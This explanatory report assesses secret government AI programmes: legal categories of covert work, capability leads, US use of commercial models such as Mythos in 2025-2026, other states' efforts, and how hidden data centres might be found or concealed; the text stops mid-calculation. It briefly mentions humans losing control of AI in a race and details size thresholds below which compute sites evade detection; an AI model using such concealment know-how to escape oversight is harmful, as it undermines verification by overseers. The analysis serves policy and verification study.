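# Government covert AI programmes and the strategic value of a capability lead

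## What a covert AI programme is and what an assessment must answer

A covert AI programme is a state effort in artificial intelligence whose existence or true capability the state hides from its rivals and the public. To gain a secret capability, a government can train its own system or get early access to a model that a company has built but not released. It can also use a publicly known model and keep secret what it finds, for instance a flaw in a widely used operating system that the manufacturer has not noticed. The advantage lasts until rivals, or models that anyone can download, catch up. Much of an assessment therefore concerns when the state got the capability, when a rival will get it, and when everyone will have it.

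### Covert programmes, classified programmes and covert action

Most secret government work is classified rather than covert in this sense, meaning that outsiders know the programme exists but not its details. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms on secret safety measures*, reported a similar case in August, in which the public knows that the White House and AI companies are working together on safety measures but not what the measures are.

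The boundary between classified and covert is less clear when the secret is the capability itself. If a rival knows that an intelligence agency runs AI models and has a fair idea of what they can do, but not of how they work, the programme is classified. If the agency has kept the rival believing that its models are a year less advanced than they are, the programme is covert, even though its existence is common knowledge. Governments probably hide how capable their AI is more often than they hide a whole programme, since any large government is expected to do some AI work.

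The US Department of Defense's *DoDI 5205.11* (2024) defines grades of secrecy for special access programmes, which carry stricter security rules than other information at the same classification level. An acknowledged programme is one whose existence may be made public while its technologies and techniques stay classified. An unacknowledged programme is one whose existence officials may not confirm to anybody without authorisation. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of Timber Wind, a nuclear rocket project whose existence was once classified. A waived programme is an unacknowledged one that the Secretary of Defense has also exempted from the usual reporting, on the ground that reporting would harm national security. On each defence or intelligence committee in Congress, only the chair, the senior minority member, the staff directors and one security manager ordinarily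 have access to a waived programme. The Federation puts the number of defence committee members who may be told of one at eight. A covert American AI programme could therefore operate lawfully without most members of Congress knowing that it existed.

DeVine (2022), in *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*, explains that covert action in American law means an activity by which the US government tries to influence political, economic or military conditions in another country while intending to hide its own role. In 1953, for example, President Eisenhower authorised the CIA to orchestrate the overthrow of Iran's elected government. US sponsorship was secret, although the overthrow itself was public. DeVine contrasts covert action with clandestine operations, in which an agency conceals the activity itself.

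Under US law, covert action is an attempt to influence conditions abroad while hiding the government's role, so building a model in secret at home does not qualify. Spying with the model does not qualify either, because Congress excluded activities whose main purpose is to collect intelligence. Using the model to shut down a foreign port and hiding who did it probably would qualify, unless the armed forces did it as part of a conflict in which the United States openly takes part. The same would be true of a commercial model that anybody can rent. Covert action requires a finding, which is a written presidential authorisation, and generally prior notice to the intelligence committees. A secret training programme needs no finding, so the record of covert action is the wrong place to look for evidence of one.

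### How a capability comes to exist, and how it gets out

A current AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Developers train the model by running enormous amounts of data through it on specialised chips and adjusting the numbers a little at a time so that its outputs improve. The chips sit in data centres, large buildings that need a lot of electricity and cooling. Analysts often measure the chips' combined computing power in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), training with ever more data and computing power has steadily improved performance for at least a decade. Because of this regularity, an outsider can roughly estimate what a state's models might be able to do from the chips it has.

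A trained model is a file that is easy to copy, however much it cost to make. Running one copy takes far fewer chips than training did. A government that wants to train a leading model in secret has to hide buildings and power lines, whereas a thief needs only some storage and access to a computer that holds the file.

Who can use a model depends on what its developer does with the file containing its weights. An internal model is one that a company or state uses without releasing it. Companies also sell access to models as a service, in which customers send questions over the internet and the weights stay on the company's machines. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall them.

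Capabilities tend to pass from internal models to open-weight ones, lately within months rather than years, partly because other developers also have chips, data and good engineers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) gives two more reasons in a joint report on Chinese models. It found that much of the apparent progress of Chinese developers rests on capabilities they extracted from American models. Extraction usually means asking someone else's model many questions and training one's own on the answers. The committee also found that China distributes open-weight models as a deliberate strategy, backed by state policy and capital, and that American businesses already use these near-frontier models widely. Capabilities can also be stolen, and Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any national advantage in AI short-lived.

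The extraction finding matters for secret programmes because outsiders cannot query an internal model. If Chinese developers depend on the answers of American models, a capability kept wholly internal should take longer to reach the open models, and the delays that analysts observe for released models would understate the delay for a secret one. If the developers' progress is mostly their own, keeping a model internal adds little time. The committee was arguing for penalties on extraction and for an American alternative to the Chinese models, so it had some reason to stress dependence, and its finding needs independent support.

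### The call for a new Manhattan Project

The best-known official call for a state race to advanced AI is the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Congress created the commission in 2000 to report on how economic relations with China affect American security. All 12 members approved the report. The first of its 32 recommendations, and one of the ten the commission ranked highest, was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commission wanted the executive branch to have multiyear contracting authority and funding for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the Secretary of Defense to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the top grade in the system that puts government orders ahead of a supplier's other business.

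The commission's recommendation is evidence that an official body wanted a race, but not that a covert programme exists. The wartime Manhattan Project was secret, whereas the commission proposed a programme that Congress would vote for, and wrote about pace, money and supply rather than secrecy. The commission also described AGI in two ways in the same sentence, first as systems at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains and then as systems that would surpass the sharpest minds at every task. Those are different thresholds, possibly years apart, so an assessor could not use them to tell when anybody had won the race.

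Commentators still made the Manhattan Project comparison in 2025, when the Trump administration began the Genesis Mission, which combines the Department of Energy's resources with those of technology companies. A writer in the South China Morning Post objected that the federal government owned the wartime project but is now more like a tenant of the companies. This affects secrecy because a government that relies on companies for its capability shares the secret with their staff.

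Rendall and colleagues treat the commission's call as part of a narrative that the superpowers are already racing, and they see three dangers in acting on it: the rival may win, the race may cause a war, and humans may lose control of the systems altogether. They add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) attacked the comparison more directly, arguing in September that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Gibbons thinks earlier writers neglected three parts of the analogy: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing itself. She finds a real likeness in command and control, because an American president can order a nuclear launch alone and the head of a leading AI company can similarly decide alone to release a model. She grants that the analogy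 helps insofar as it shows the danger of leaving so much to one person. But a launch kills directly and within the hour, while the harm from a model comes later, when other people use it maliciously at scale. Citing two other writers, she adds that nuclear weapons have no counterpart to the public release of a general capability that users can keep improving.

That missing counterpart is probably the most important difference for a secret programme. An essay from the Modern War Institute names the brief American monopoly on the atomic bomb among the lessons that officials and experts draw for superintelligence. That monopoly ended when another state built its own bomb, and nobody could have downloaded one. Rendall and colleagues also observe that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting", and that tests of what it can do are imprecise, so two states may each believe they are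 ahead.

Nuclear history is still useful. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 scholarly works, reports that critics often fault nuclear-inspired proposals for ignoring differences between the two fields, but argues that such analogies can inform policy. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) distinguishes what eight decades of nuclear governance can teach from what they cannot, and argues that governing AI at home is the more urgent work. An assessor can draw on arms control for a narrow point such as inspection without assuming that AI is a single device that one side gets first.

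### Lead, window and the case of State A

A capability lead is the length of time between one actor gaining an AI capability and a given rival gaining it. A lead is always specific to a task and a rival. A state may be a year ahead of its neighbour in using AI to find software flaws but behind it in using AI to guide drones. A window is the period in which a state has a capability that no rival has and no openly available model provides.

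An invented case shows how the two fit together. State A secretly obtains an AI system that finds flaws in software, of the sort that let an intruder into a computer network. State B is its rival. Developers of open-weight models are catching up with both. Count months from the day A's system first works, and suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that B's own engineers would match the system in month 12 and that an open-weight model will match it in month 8. B can download that model, so the date on which B has the capability is

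$$t_B = \min(12,\ 8) = 8.$$

A's lead over B is 8 months. A planner in State A who compared only the two states' laboratories would have counted on 12 and overestimated the lead by half. (Downloading a model is not quite the same as being able to use it well. B also needs chips to run many copies, and people who know what to do with a flaw, so its real date may fall somewhat later than month 8.)

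Now add a State C that reaches the same capability in month 5 and tells nobody. The window closes with the first arrival of any kind:

$$W = \min(t_B,\ t_C,\ t_{\text{open}}) - t_A = \min(8,\ 8,\ 5) - 0 = 5.$$

A's lead over B is still 8 months, but its window is 5, and A may never learn that the window has closed.

If B discovers A's system in month 3, both numbers stay the same, because knowing about the system does not let B use it to find flaws. But B can then disconnect vulnerable networks, speed up its own work or threaten A. Individual flaws can also stop being useful before the system does. For example, a software company may repair one by chance in month 2 while the system goes on finding others.

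Anyone assessing A's programme, whether in B's intelligence service or at a newspaper, has to answer eight questions. Their order matters because most of the answers depend on earlier ones.

1. What does A hold? Some of the evidence will be documents, such as budgets and contracts. Some will be press reports from unnamed officials, and some will be inference, for instance from purchases of chips. A claim should keep its label when it passes into the next step.
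2. Can A keep it hidden? That depends on how A got the system. A's own training run leaves buildings and power lines to find, while access to a company's internal model leaves employees who know.
3. How far ahead is A? The answer needs a named task and a named rival, and open-weight models belong in the comparison.
4. How long will the advantage last? A lead of 8 months on the first day is a lead of 2 months by month 6 if nothing else changes, and A's system may improve in the meantime.
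5. When would A use what it has? Breaking into B's networks may reveal the flaw, and waiting risks losing it to a repair.
6. What can A achieve with it? Entry into a network is not yet a military or political result.
7. How will B and others react, to the programme itself or to a mere suspicion of it? B may race, take fewer precautions, sabotage A's data centres or go to war.
8. What would lower the danger? A could disclose some of what it holds, accept inspection, or put the programme under stronger oversight at home, and each of these may cost it part of the advantage.

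## Finding out what a state holds in secret

An assessor who suspects State A of having a secret capability has to ask how A could have obtained it, because each route needs different resources and leaves different traces. A state can train a model itself, adapt a commercial model with classified data, get early access to a company's unreleased model, restrict others' access to a model, or keep secret a discovery made with a model.

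### What each route needs

Training a leading model takes the most resources. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used a cluster of 200,000 Nvidia chips to train Grok 4 in 2025, and the largest training runs of late 2026 probably use more computing power. A state starting from nothing would also need several hundred researchers and engineers, many of whom would have to disappear from prominent jobs. It would probably need a year or two to put up the buildings, work through failed attempts and complete the final training run.

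Adapting a commercial model skips most of this. A common approximation puts the computation needed to train a model at

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens, the fragments of words that the model reads. If an agency goes on training the same model on a further $D'$ tokens, the extra computation is $6ND'$, which is the fraction $D'/D$ of the original. Suppose a company trained its model on 15 trillion tokens with 100,000 chips in 90 days, or 9 million chip-days, and an agency adds 0.1 trillion tokens of intercepted messages and old reports. (The numbers are illustrative.) The agency then needs

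$$9{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{0.1}{15} = 60{,}000 \text{ chip-days},$$

or 1,000 chips for 60 days. A few dozen engineers could do the work in an existing data centre.

The calculation covers only the extra reading. Training a model by trial and error to break into networks would take more, and running it for thousands of analysts could take more still. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report from May, is the best public account of the practical difficulties. According to current and former officials, the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA, which intercepts communications and breaks codes) and other agencies lacked the Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips that the newest versions of ChatGPT required. Those chips need a lot of power and special liquid cooling. Classified work runs in physically separate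 data centres, and companies cannot quickly convert commercial sites for it, so the shortage would have lasted for some time even after the money was available.

Agencies also need the developer's permission. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon did not cover the NSA, so the two sides had to reach a separate deal. Anthropic was finishing a classified contract with the NSA that would keep its model away from Americans' data.

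Early access to an unreleased model needs very few government chips, because the developer can run the model on its own machines. The state does need the developer's consent and a team of skilled testers. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised government partners more early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and offered technical staff and computing power for the testing. The access may last only weeks, but a software flaw that the testers find can stay useful for much longer.

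A government needs either legal authority or the developer's voluntary agreement to restrict other people's access to a model. Restricting access holds others back without adding to the state's own capabilities. It is conspicuous if the model is already on sale, and much less so if the public has never heard of it.

The easiest way for a state to keep an advantage secret is to withhold a discovery, since only the people who know about it have to stay silent. A flaw in an operating system would fit on a memory stick, and so would a mathematical result such as the weaknesses in encryption that OpenAI and Anthropic researchers found in 2026.

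### Why a state may not need to nationalise AI

If a government waits for a company to train the model, the conspicuous work of building the data centre, signing power contracts and hiring staff happens under the company's name. The government then adds classified data, some chips and a list of targets, inside agencies that everyone already expects to be secretive. Most military technology works this way. Makers of steel, computers and jet engines sell to civilians, and an air force keeps secret only the last few steps that turn their products into a bomber. If AI follows the same pattern, a state that wants secret capabilities does not need to nationalise its AI companies, and nationalising one would draw attention.

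In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that around 2027 the American government would take charge of developing AGI and move a core team of a few hundred researchers to a secure location.

The disagreement is about whether the military value lies in the model itself or in what an agency adds to it. If a model becomes dangerous only once an agency adds its own data and tools, the agency can guard those and let the company sell the model. If the model can do the military work without those additions, the weights themselves must be kept secret, because a thief who copies them needs nothing from the agency. Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, is some evidence that the value lies in the model, because it found flaws in classified American systems within hours. Even so, a government can ask to see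 models early and stop their sale without owning them, and the United States did both in 2026.

Borrowing a company's model limits what a state can keep to itself. Once the company releases the model, the state's only remaining lead is in what it added or discovered. The later steps are easier to hide than training, but they don't always stay secret. In the chip shortage, the agencies needed billions of dollars of equipment just to run other people's models, and officials told reporters about it.

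### Grading the evidence

Evidence about secret programmes comes in roughly five grades: official documents, statements by named officials, statements by unnamed sources, traces of procurement, and inferences from building sites. Each claim has its own grade, even when several appear in the same publication.

An official document is the best evidence of what a government has authorised, but weak evidence of whether anybody has acted on it. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is the text of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June. It authorises the NSA's director to decide which models are advanced enough in hacking to count as a "covered frontier model", but it isn't proof that any company has handed one over.

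An official letter can also make a press report look like government confirmation. In the *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that the government had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal centre that tests AI models, to stop publishing its findings. The letter shows that Budd was worried, but his source for the instruction was a Wall Street Journal article.

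Named officials stake their reputations on what they say, but they choose their words carefully. In July 2025 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, told The Washington Times (2025) that the agency had "in-house capabilities" and was bringing models onto the "high side", meaning its classified networks. "In-house capabilities" could describe a model the CIA trained from scratch or, equally well, a commercial model behind a CIA login page, and a deputy director has no reason to say which.

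Several unnamed current and former officials described the $9 billion request for chips, in detail that later events could confirm or refute because Congress still had to approve the money. A White House spokesman attacked the leak as selective and unverified and declined to discuss the shortage. The officials' account is much stronger evidence than one anonymous remark, but weaker than a published budget.

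Procurement records are useful when officials will not talk. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology have collected more than 2,800 AI-related contract notices that China's military published in 2023 and 2024. Each notice shows what a unit wanted and who won the contract, but not whether the product worked. The most sensitive purchases are probably never published.

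The last grade is inference from construction. American agencies run their classified models mainly on Amazon's cloud, and in 2025 Amazon announced a $50 billion upgrade of its government cloud services. An observer can use the size and power supply of one of the new data centres to estimate how many chips it will hold, but can only guess whether those chips will train a secret model, run ChatGPT for analysts or store satellite pictures.

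### The American record, 2025 and 2026

Ellis said in his interview that, besides the models already in use, the CIA's science directorate, its laboratories and its investment arm, In-Q-Tel, were looking at different approaches to AGI. He declined to describe those approaches. So some kind of secret research was under way in the summer of 2025, but its size is unknown.

Much more came out in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos and held it back from general release because of its hacking ability. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the NSA had the model even though the Pentagon, its parent department, had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Pentagon and Anthropic were in dispute because the Pentagon demanded the use of Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes and the company refused. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber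 war playbook* (2026) reported that, at the end of the month, the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing institute had access, but CISA, the agency that defends civilian government networks, did not.

Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, was building systems that could swap one model for another. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, said that operators might even want an open-source model made in China. The Decoder, relaying a Politico report, describes a task force of Cyber Command and the NSA that would work out how to put Silicon Valley's models safely on the most secret networks. These are efforts to adapt to models built by others, and an organisation that expected its own secret model to be the best would have less reason to make them.

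The June order then gave early access a formal basis. A developer can let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to "other trusted partners", subject to rules on confidentiality and nondisclosure. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Participation is voluntary, and the section on frontier models does not authorise a compulsory licence.

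Press accounts often describe the 30 days as a head start on the public. The order in fact counts back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public one. If the partners have the model to themselves for 60 days, the government is

$$30 + 60 = 90 \text{ days}$$

ahead of the public.

The order also created a clearinghouse in which government and industry find software flaws and coordinate their repair, but it is no guide to how many flaws agencies keep to themselves.

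At a Senate hearing on 11 June, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, said that Mythos had broken into nearly all of the government's classified systems within hours. He named General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and Cyber Command, as his source. Finley (2026) reported a much weaker version for the Associated Press in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. An unnamed official confirmed that Anthropic and intelligence agencies had tested the model on highly secure systems and that it had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours. The official added that this did not mean Mythos could exploit them in that time.

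Warner, the named source, makes the stronger claim, but he was repeating what somebody else had told him, and Rudd's agency declined to comment. Both accounts include the tests and the model's quick discovery of flaws, so an assessor can rely on those points. The claim that an AI took over most of America's secret networks in an afternoon rests on one second-hand sentence. Newspapers across North America printed the same Associated Press story, but the copies add no support because they all go back to one official.

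On 12 June the government took a much less targeted measure, an export-control order on two models Anthropic had released three days earlier. Fable 5, a version of Anthropic's newest model with strong safeguards, had gone to the general public, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon and barred all foreign nationals from both models, including the company's own foreign employees. Because Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, it switched both models off for everyone.

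The government did not publish the order (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*), and accounts of its motive differ. Anthropic said that the letter contained no specific details and that the government seemed to be worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. According to Reuters, which obtained the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models (relayed in Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*). These accounts are compatible, since a letter can include a general fear without the technical evidence for it. Capacity, a trade magazine, adds that officials had first asked Anthropic to pause the release voluntarily, without success.

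Anthropic later said that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws, and that several weaker models could find the same ones. The company had an interest in saying so, but others could repeat such a test.

The models returned gradually. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* made public a letter of 26 June in which Lutnick wrote that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 again. Capacity reported that these were about 100 American agencies and companies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on sale the next day. For a few days, selected American organisations had the strongest model of its kind while nobody else had even the weaker version.

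The episode is strong evidence that Washington can cut off a model within hours, but weak evidence that it did so to gain an advantage. It does look like a state arranging a lead for itself, and an assessor in Beijing may well have read it that way. But sources told Defense One (2026) that the controls could disrupt some of the NSA's own work, and parts of the agency did lose access to Mythos 5 for a time. A government that planned to keep the model for its spies would presumably have exempted them first. The episode also shows how easily an agency can lose a borrowed capability, since one department took away another's tool by sending a letter.

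The same month, OpenAI gave its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of approved customers after a request from the government, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported. The public got the model in July. A request that a company accepts leaves much less evidence than an export control, since it produces no order, no angry customers and little for lawyers to dispute. If American officials want to hold models back in secret, they would probably use requests like this one.

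In August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework that the June order called for. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that officials would not reveal its contents, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. The framework is not classified, but the public cannot read it, and the tests and thresholds are classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, so the companies being examined knew more about the rules than most of Congress did.

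NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba gave the clearest statement of the agency's ambitions when he told a conference audience, after GPT-5.6's public release, that "we want access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* reports that he did not name the models the agency uses or say whether any company had given it an unreleased one. "Access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, borrowing it to test classified networks, or running a copy on government machines, which is the only one of the three that would still work if the company and the agency fell out.

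Defense One also relayed a New York Times report that goes further than anything Kosiba said. Current and former officials told the newspaper that the NSA was using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. This is the closest the American record comes to showing a secret offensive capability, but the officials were unnamed and described a trial of the model's ability rather than an operation.

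In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump announced the task force on social media and that its members include the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office. It will coordinate federal policy and consult consumers, companies and religious organisations. Despite its name and leader, the task force is not evidence of a secret programme, though Clayton could run one alongside it.

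The latest report, from 6 December, is *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). VandeHei wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He also reported that officials had asked the leading companies to pause work that might help break encryption, and that it was unclear whether all of them did.

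VandeHei named none of the rejected models and cited no source for them, not even an anonymous one. If he is right, the published order, which makes access voluntary and bans licensing, describes only the milder part of what the government does. The Fable and GPT-5.6 episodes make that plausible. But they may also be two of the "several" models he had in mind, in which case his claim contains less new information than it seems to.

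This evidence points much more to a government using commercial AI models than to one secretly building its own. The documents and reporting concern access to commercial models, the chips to run them and the authority to delay them, and none describes a secret training run. The one large federal effort to build AI systems, the Genesis Mission, is public. The executive order behind it set published deadlines for the Department of Energy, and the department named 24 organisations that had signed agreements to take part. Classified AI work may well go on in the same national laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons, but that would need separate evidence.

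### China, Israel, Britain and Russia

Britain's route is the easiest to see. Axios reports that the NSA's British counterparts have said they have access to Mythos through the country's AI Security Institute, and Anthropic lists the institute among those who attacked Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. This is early access, much as in the United States. There is little public information about what British spies have done with it.

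Israel is the clearest reported case of an intelligence service training a language model on intercepted material. The Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, reported in March 2025 that Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, was building a model like ChatGPT from Arabic phone calls and text messages collected through surveillance of Palestinians. The evidence is better than usual because former officials confirmed the project anonymously, and a former military intelligence technologist had already described it by name at a conference in Tel Aviv. The reporters could not establish whether the unit had put the model to use. A model for searching Arabic conversations is a specialised tool, and a state can lead the world in such tools while lagging far behind in general AI.

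The evidence on China is plentiful but mostly indirect. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers with links to the Chinese military had adapted an early version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, for military intelligence work. The researchers had described the work in a published paper, so it was hardly covert, but it shows that any state can download such a model and adapt it cheaply. A year later Anthropic disclosed that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had secretly used Claude, a commercial American model, in attempts to break into about thirty organisations.

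Neither case shows whether the Chinese government has a stronger model than Chinese companies have released. The Washington Times correctly wrote that many details of China's efforts are hidden from public view, but this doesn't indicate what is hidden. Ellis conceded in the same article that American intelligence had historically not watched technological targets well enough, so the US government may not know either.

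The evidence on Russia is the thinnest of the four. OpenAI and Microsoft said in February 2024 that hackers from Russian military intelligence had used OpenAI's models to research satellite communications and radar. That is evidence of a Russian service quietly making very modest use of a foreign product, but it has little bearing on whether Russia has a model of its own worth hiding.

The American record is the longest of the five partly because the United States publishes its executive orders, its senators write open letters and its officials talk to reporters. Ranking states by their number of known secret projects would therefore mostly reflect how open they are.

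### Secrecy and size

The usual mistake is to read secrecy as proof of a large programme. Intelligence agencies decline to comment on nearly everything, so a refusal carries almost no information. Suppose an assessor starts with a 10% belief that State A has a large secret training programme. If it has one, A will refuse to discuss its AI work with probability 0.95. If it hasn't, A will still refuse with probability 0.90, out of habit. After a refusal, the belief should be

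$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.10}{0.95 \times 0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.90} \approx 0.105,$$

so it has risen by half a percentage point. Now suppose that the assessor instead finds A buying chips in bulk through an unfamiliar company, and thinks this six times as likely if the programme exists (0.6 against 0.1). The belief goes to

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.10}{0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.1 \times 0.90} = 0.40.$$

These probabilities are invented, and an assessor's own will be rough. The exercise is still useful because it makes the assessor consider how often the same evidence would appear if there were little to find.

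Even a large secret purchase of chips does not prove that a state is training a frontier model. If we assume that each chip costs $60,000, including its share of the building and cooling, the $9 billion that the White House approved would buy about 150,000 chips, which is in the range of the cluster xAI used for Grok 4. An analyst abroad who knew only the sum, and that it was secret, could easily conclude that the CIA was about to train a frontier model. The officials who described the request said that the agencies had fallen behind and needed the chips to use the latest commercial models. The same chips could also train models, so a covert training programme remains possible, but in this case the government was keeping a shortage of chips secret.

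## Estimating whether a programme could stay hidden

State A could get a secret capability in several ways, but only training a large model or running one at great scale needs hardware that an outsider can look for. An assessor should therefore decide which route they suspect before drawing strong conclusions from a search for data centres.

### Signals of a large site

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and much of the cooling equipment stands outdoors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes what an analyst looks for. Cooling towers appear from above as rectangular clusters of round fans, each several feet across. Air-cooled chillers are long boxes with smaller fans that can be made out only in very sharp images. Backup generators, which have no fans, stand in evenly spaced rows along the main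 hall. A hall of the same size with lorries around its edges is probably a warehouse. Anyone can buy satellite images for roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, and a series taken over months shows how fast a site is growing. The Federation compared images of two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, with the companies' announcements and found that official timelines and permits were not reliable on their own.

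Satellite images cannot show the chips, but an analyst can estimate their number from how much heat the cooling equipment could remove. The research group Epoch AI does this for American data centres, which it finds through satellite images and building permits. Its estimates from cooling can be wrong by a factor of two, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The Federation's visual guide is also based mostly on American sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts (MW), and smaller sites may occupy ordinary buildings.

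A data centre draws electricity at an almost constant rate day and night, while an office block's demand falls in the evening. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that utility records showing this pattern are not conclusive. Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock, and the United States has 137 identified cryptocurrency mines, some drawing as much as 500 MW. A rival country's utility is also unlikely to give its records to an outside government.

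Other instruments help less. The heavy traffic between chips during a training run stays on the site's internal network, so someone monitoring the internet connection sees little of it. Vibration and noise sensors have to be near the building, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a country. Nuclear tests were much easier to detect than training runs, which release nothing comparable to radioactive debris into the air. After the Soviet Union secretly exploded a bomb in Kazakhstan, weather aircraft fitted with paper filters collected radioactive samples, according to the Modern War Institute.

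Chip sales can show that somebody has bought far more computing power than any known project needs, but not where the chips are now. Staff movements are weaker evidence. If a dozen well-known researchers leave their jobs and stop publishing at about the same time, they are probably working on something, but it may well be a start-up rather than a government programme. An informant can explain what a building is for, which a satellite can't, but may also lie. The Iraqi informant known as Curveball made up claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the United States cited them when it made its case for invading Iraq in 2003.

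### How detection fails as sites shrink

In a study published in July, Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory examined how well each method works on sites of 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents. They assumed that each H100-equivalent draws about one kilowatt, so a site with 10,000 draws about 10 MW.

A site with 10,000 AI chips fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a small building is therefore unusual enough to attract attention. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of this size or larger are mostly detectable if nobody is deliberately hiding them.

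Data centres quickly become harder to find as they shrink below 10,000 chips, because their cooling equipment looks more ordinary and there are more sites of similar size to check. A site with 1,000 chips can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits into a 12-metre container, with air conditioning like that on 43% of American commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

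The evidence for a limit near 10 MW is thin. It comes largely from a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite pictures. The program found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. A program that could find half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in 16, so these misses don't show that a 5 MW site would be undetectable. Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the total number of sites in the sample. They acknowledge that their threshold depends on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

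Deliberate concealment makes the range of possible hidden sites much wider. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but they cannot rule out concealed sites of between 10,000 and 100,000, and stress how uncertain that range is. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the leading data centres of mid-2024 had about 100,000 H100-equivalents, while xAI's Colossus 2, the most powerful of 2026, would have 1.4 million. The largest site in the uncertain range would therefore match the leading data centres of mid-2024 and have about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

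Epoch AI estimated in November that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia was also 7% of the size of Colossus 2, so outsiders can measure a site of roughly that size inside China. However, Huawei does not seem to have been hiding the site, and the same methods might not have found it if it had.

The threshold in H100-equivalents will also go out of date. A site's cooling equipment depends on how much power it uses, and newer chips do more work per watt. If State A's chips do three times as much per watt as an H100, a 10 MW site holds 30,000 H100-equivalents and looks the same from above. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power that a given capability requires. A site that was too small to matter in 2024 may therefore be large enough in 2027 without being any easier to find.

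### Counting chips instead of buildings

A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, so an assessor can also start from the number produced and ask who owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten did this with Epoch AI's data. Of 20.2 million leading AI chips in the world, Epoch AI had located the buildings that house about 15%, or some 3 million, in an effort that covered only large sites. It had traced many more, 15.7 million, to the companies that own them. That leaves

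$$20.2 - 15.7 = 4.5 \text{ million},$$

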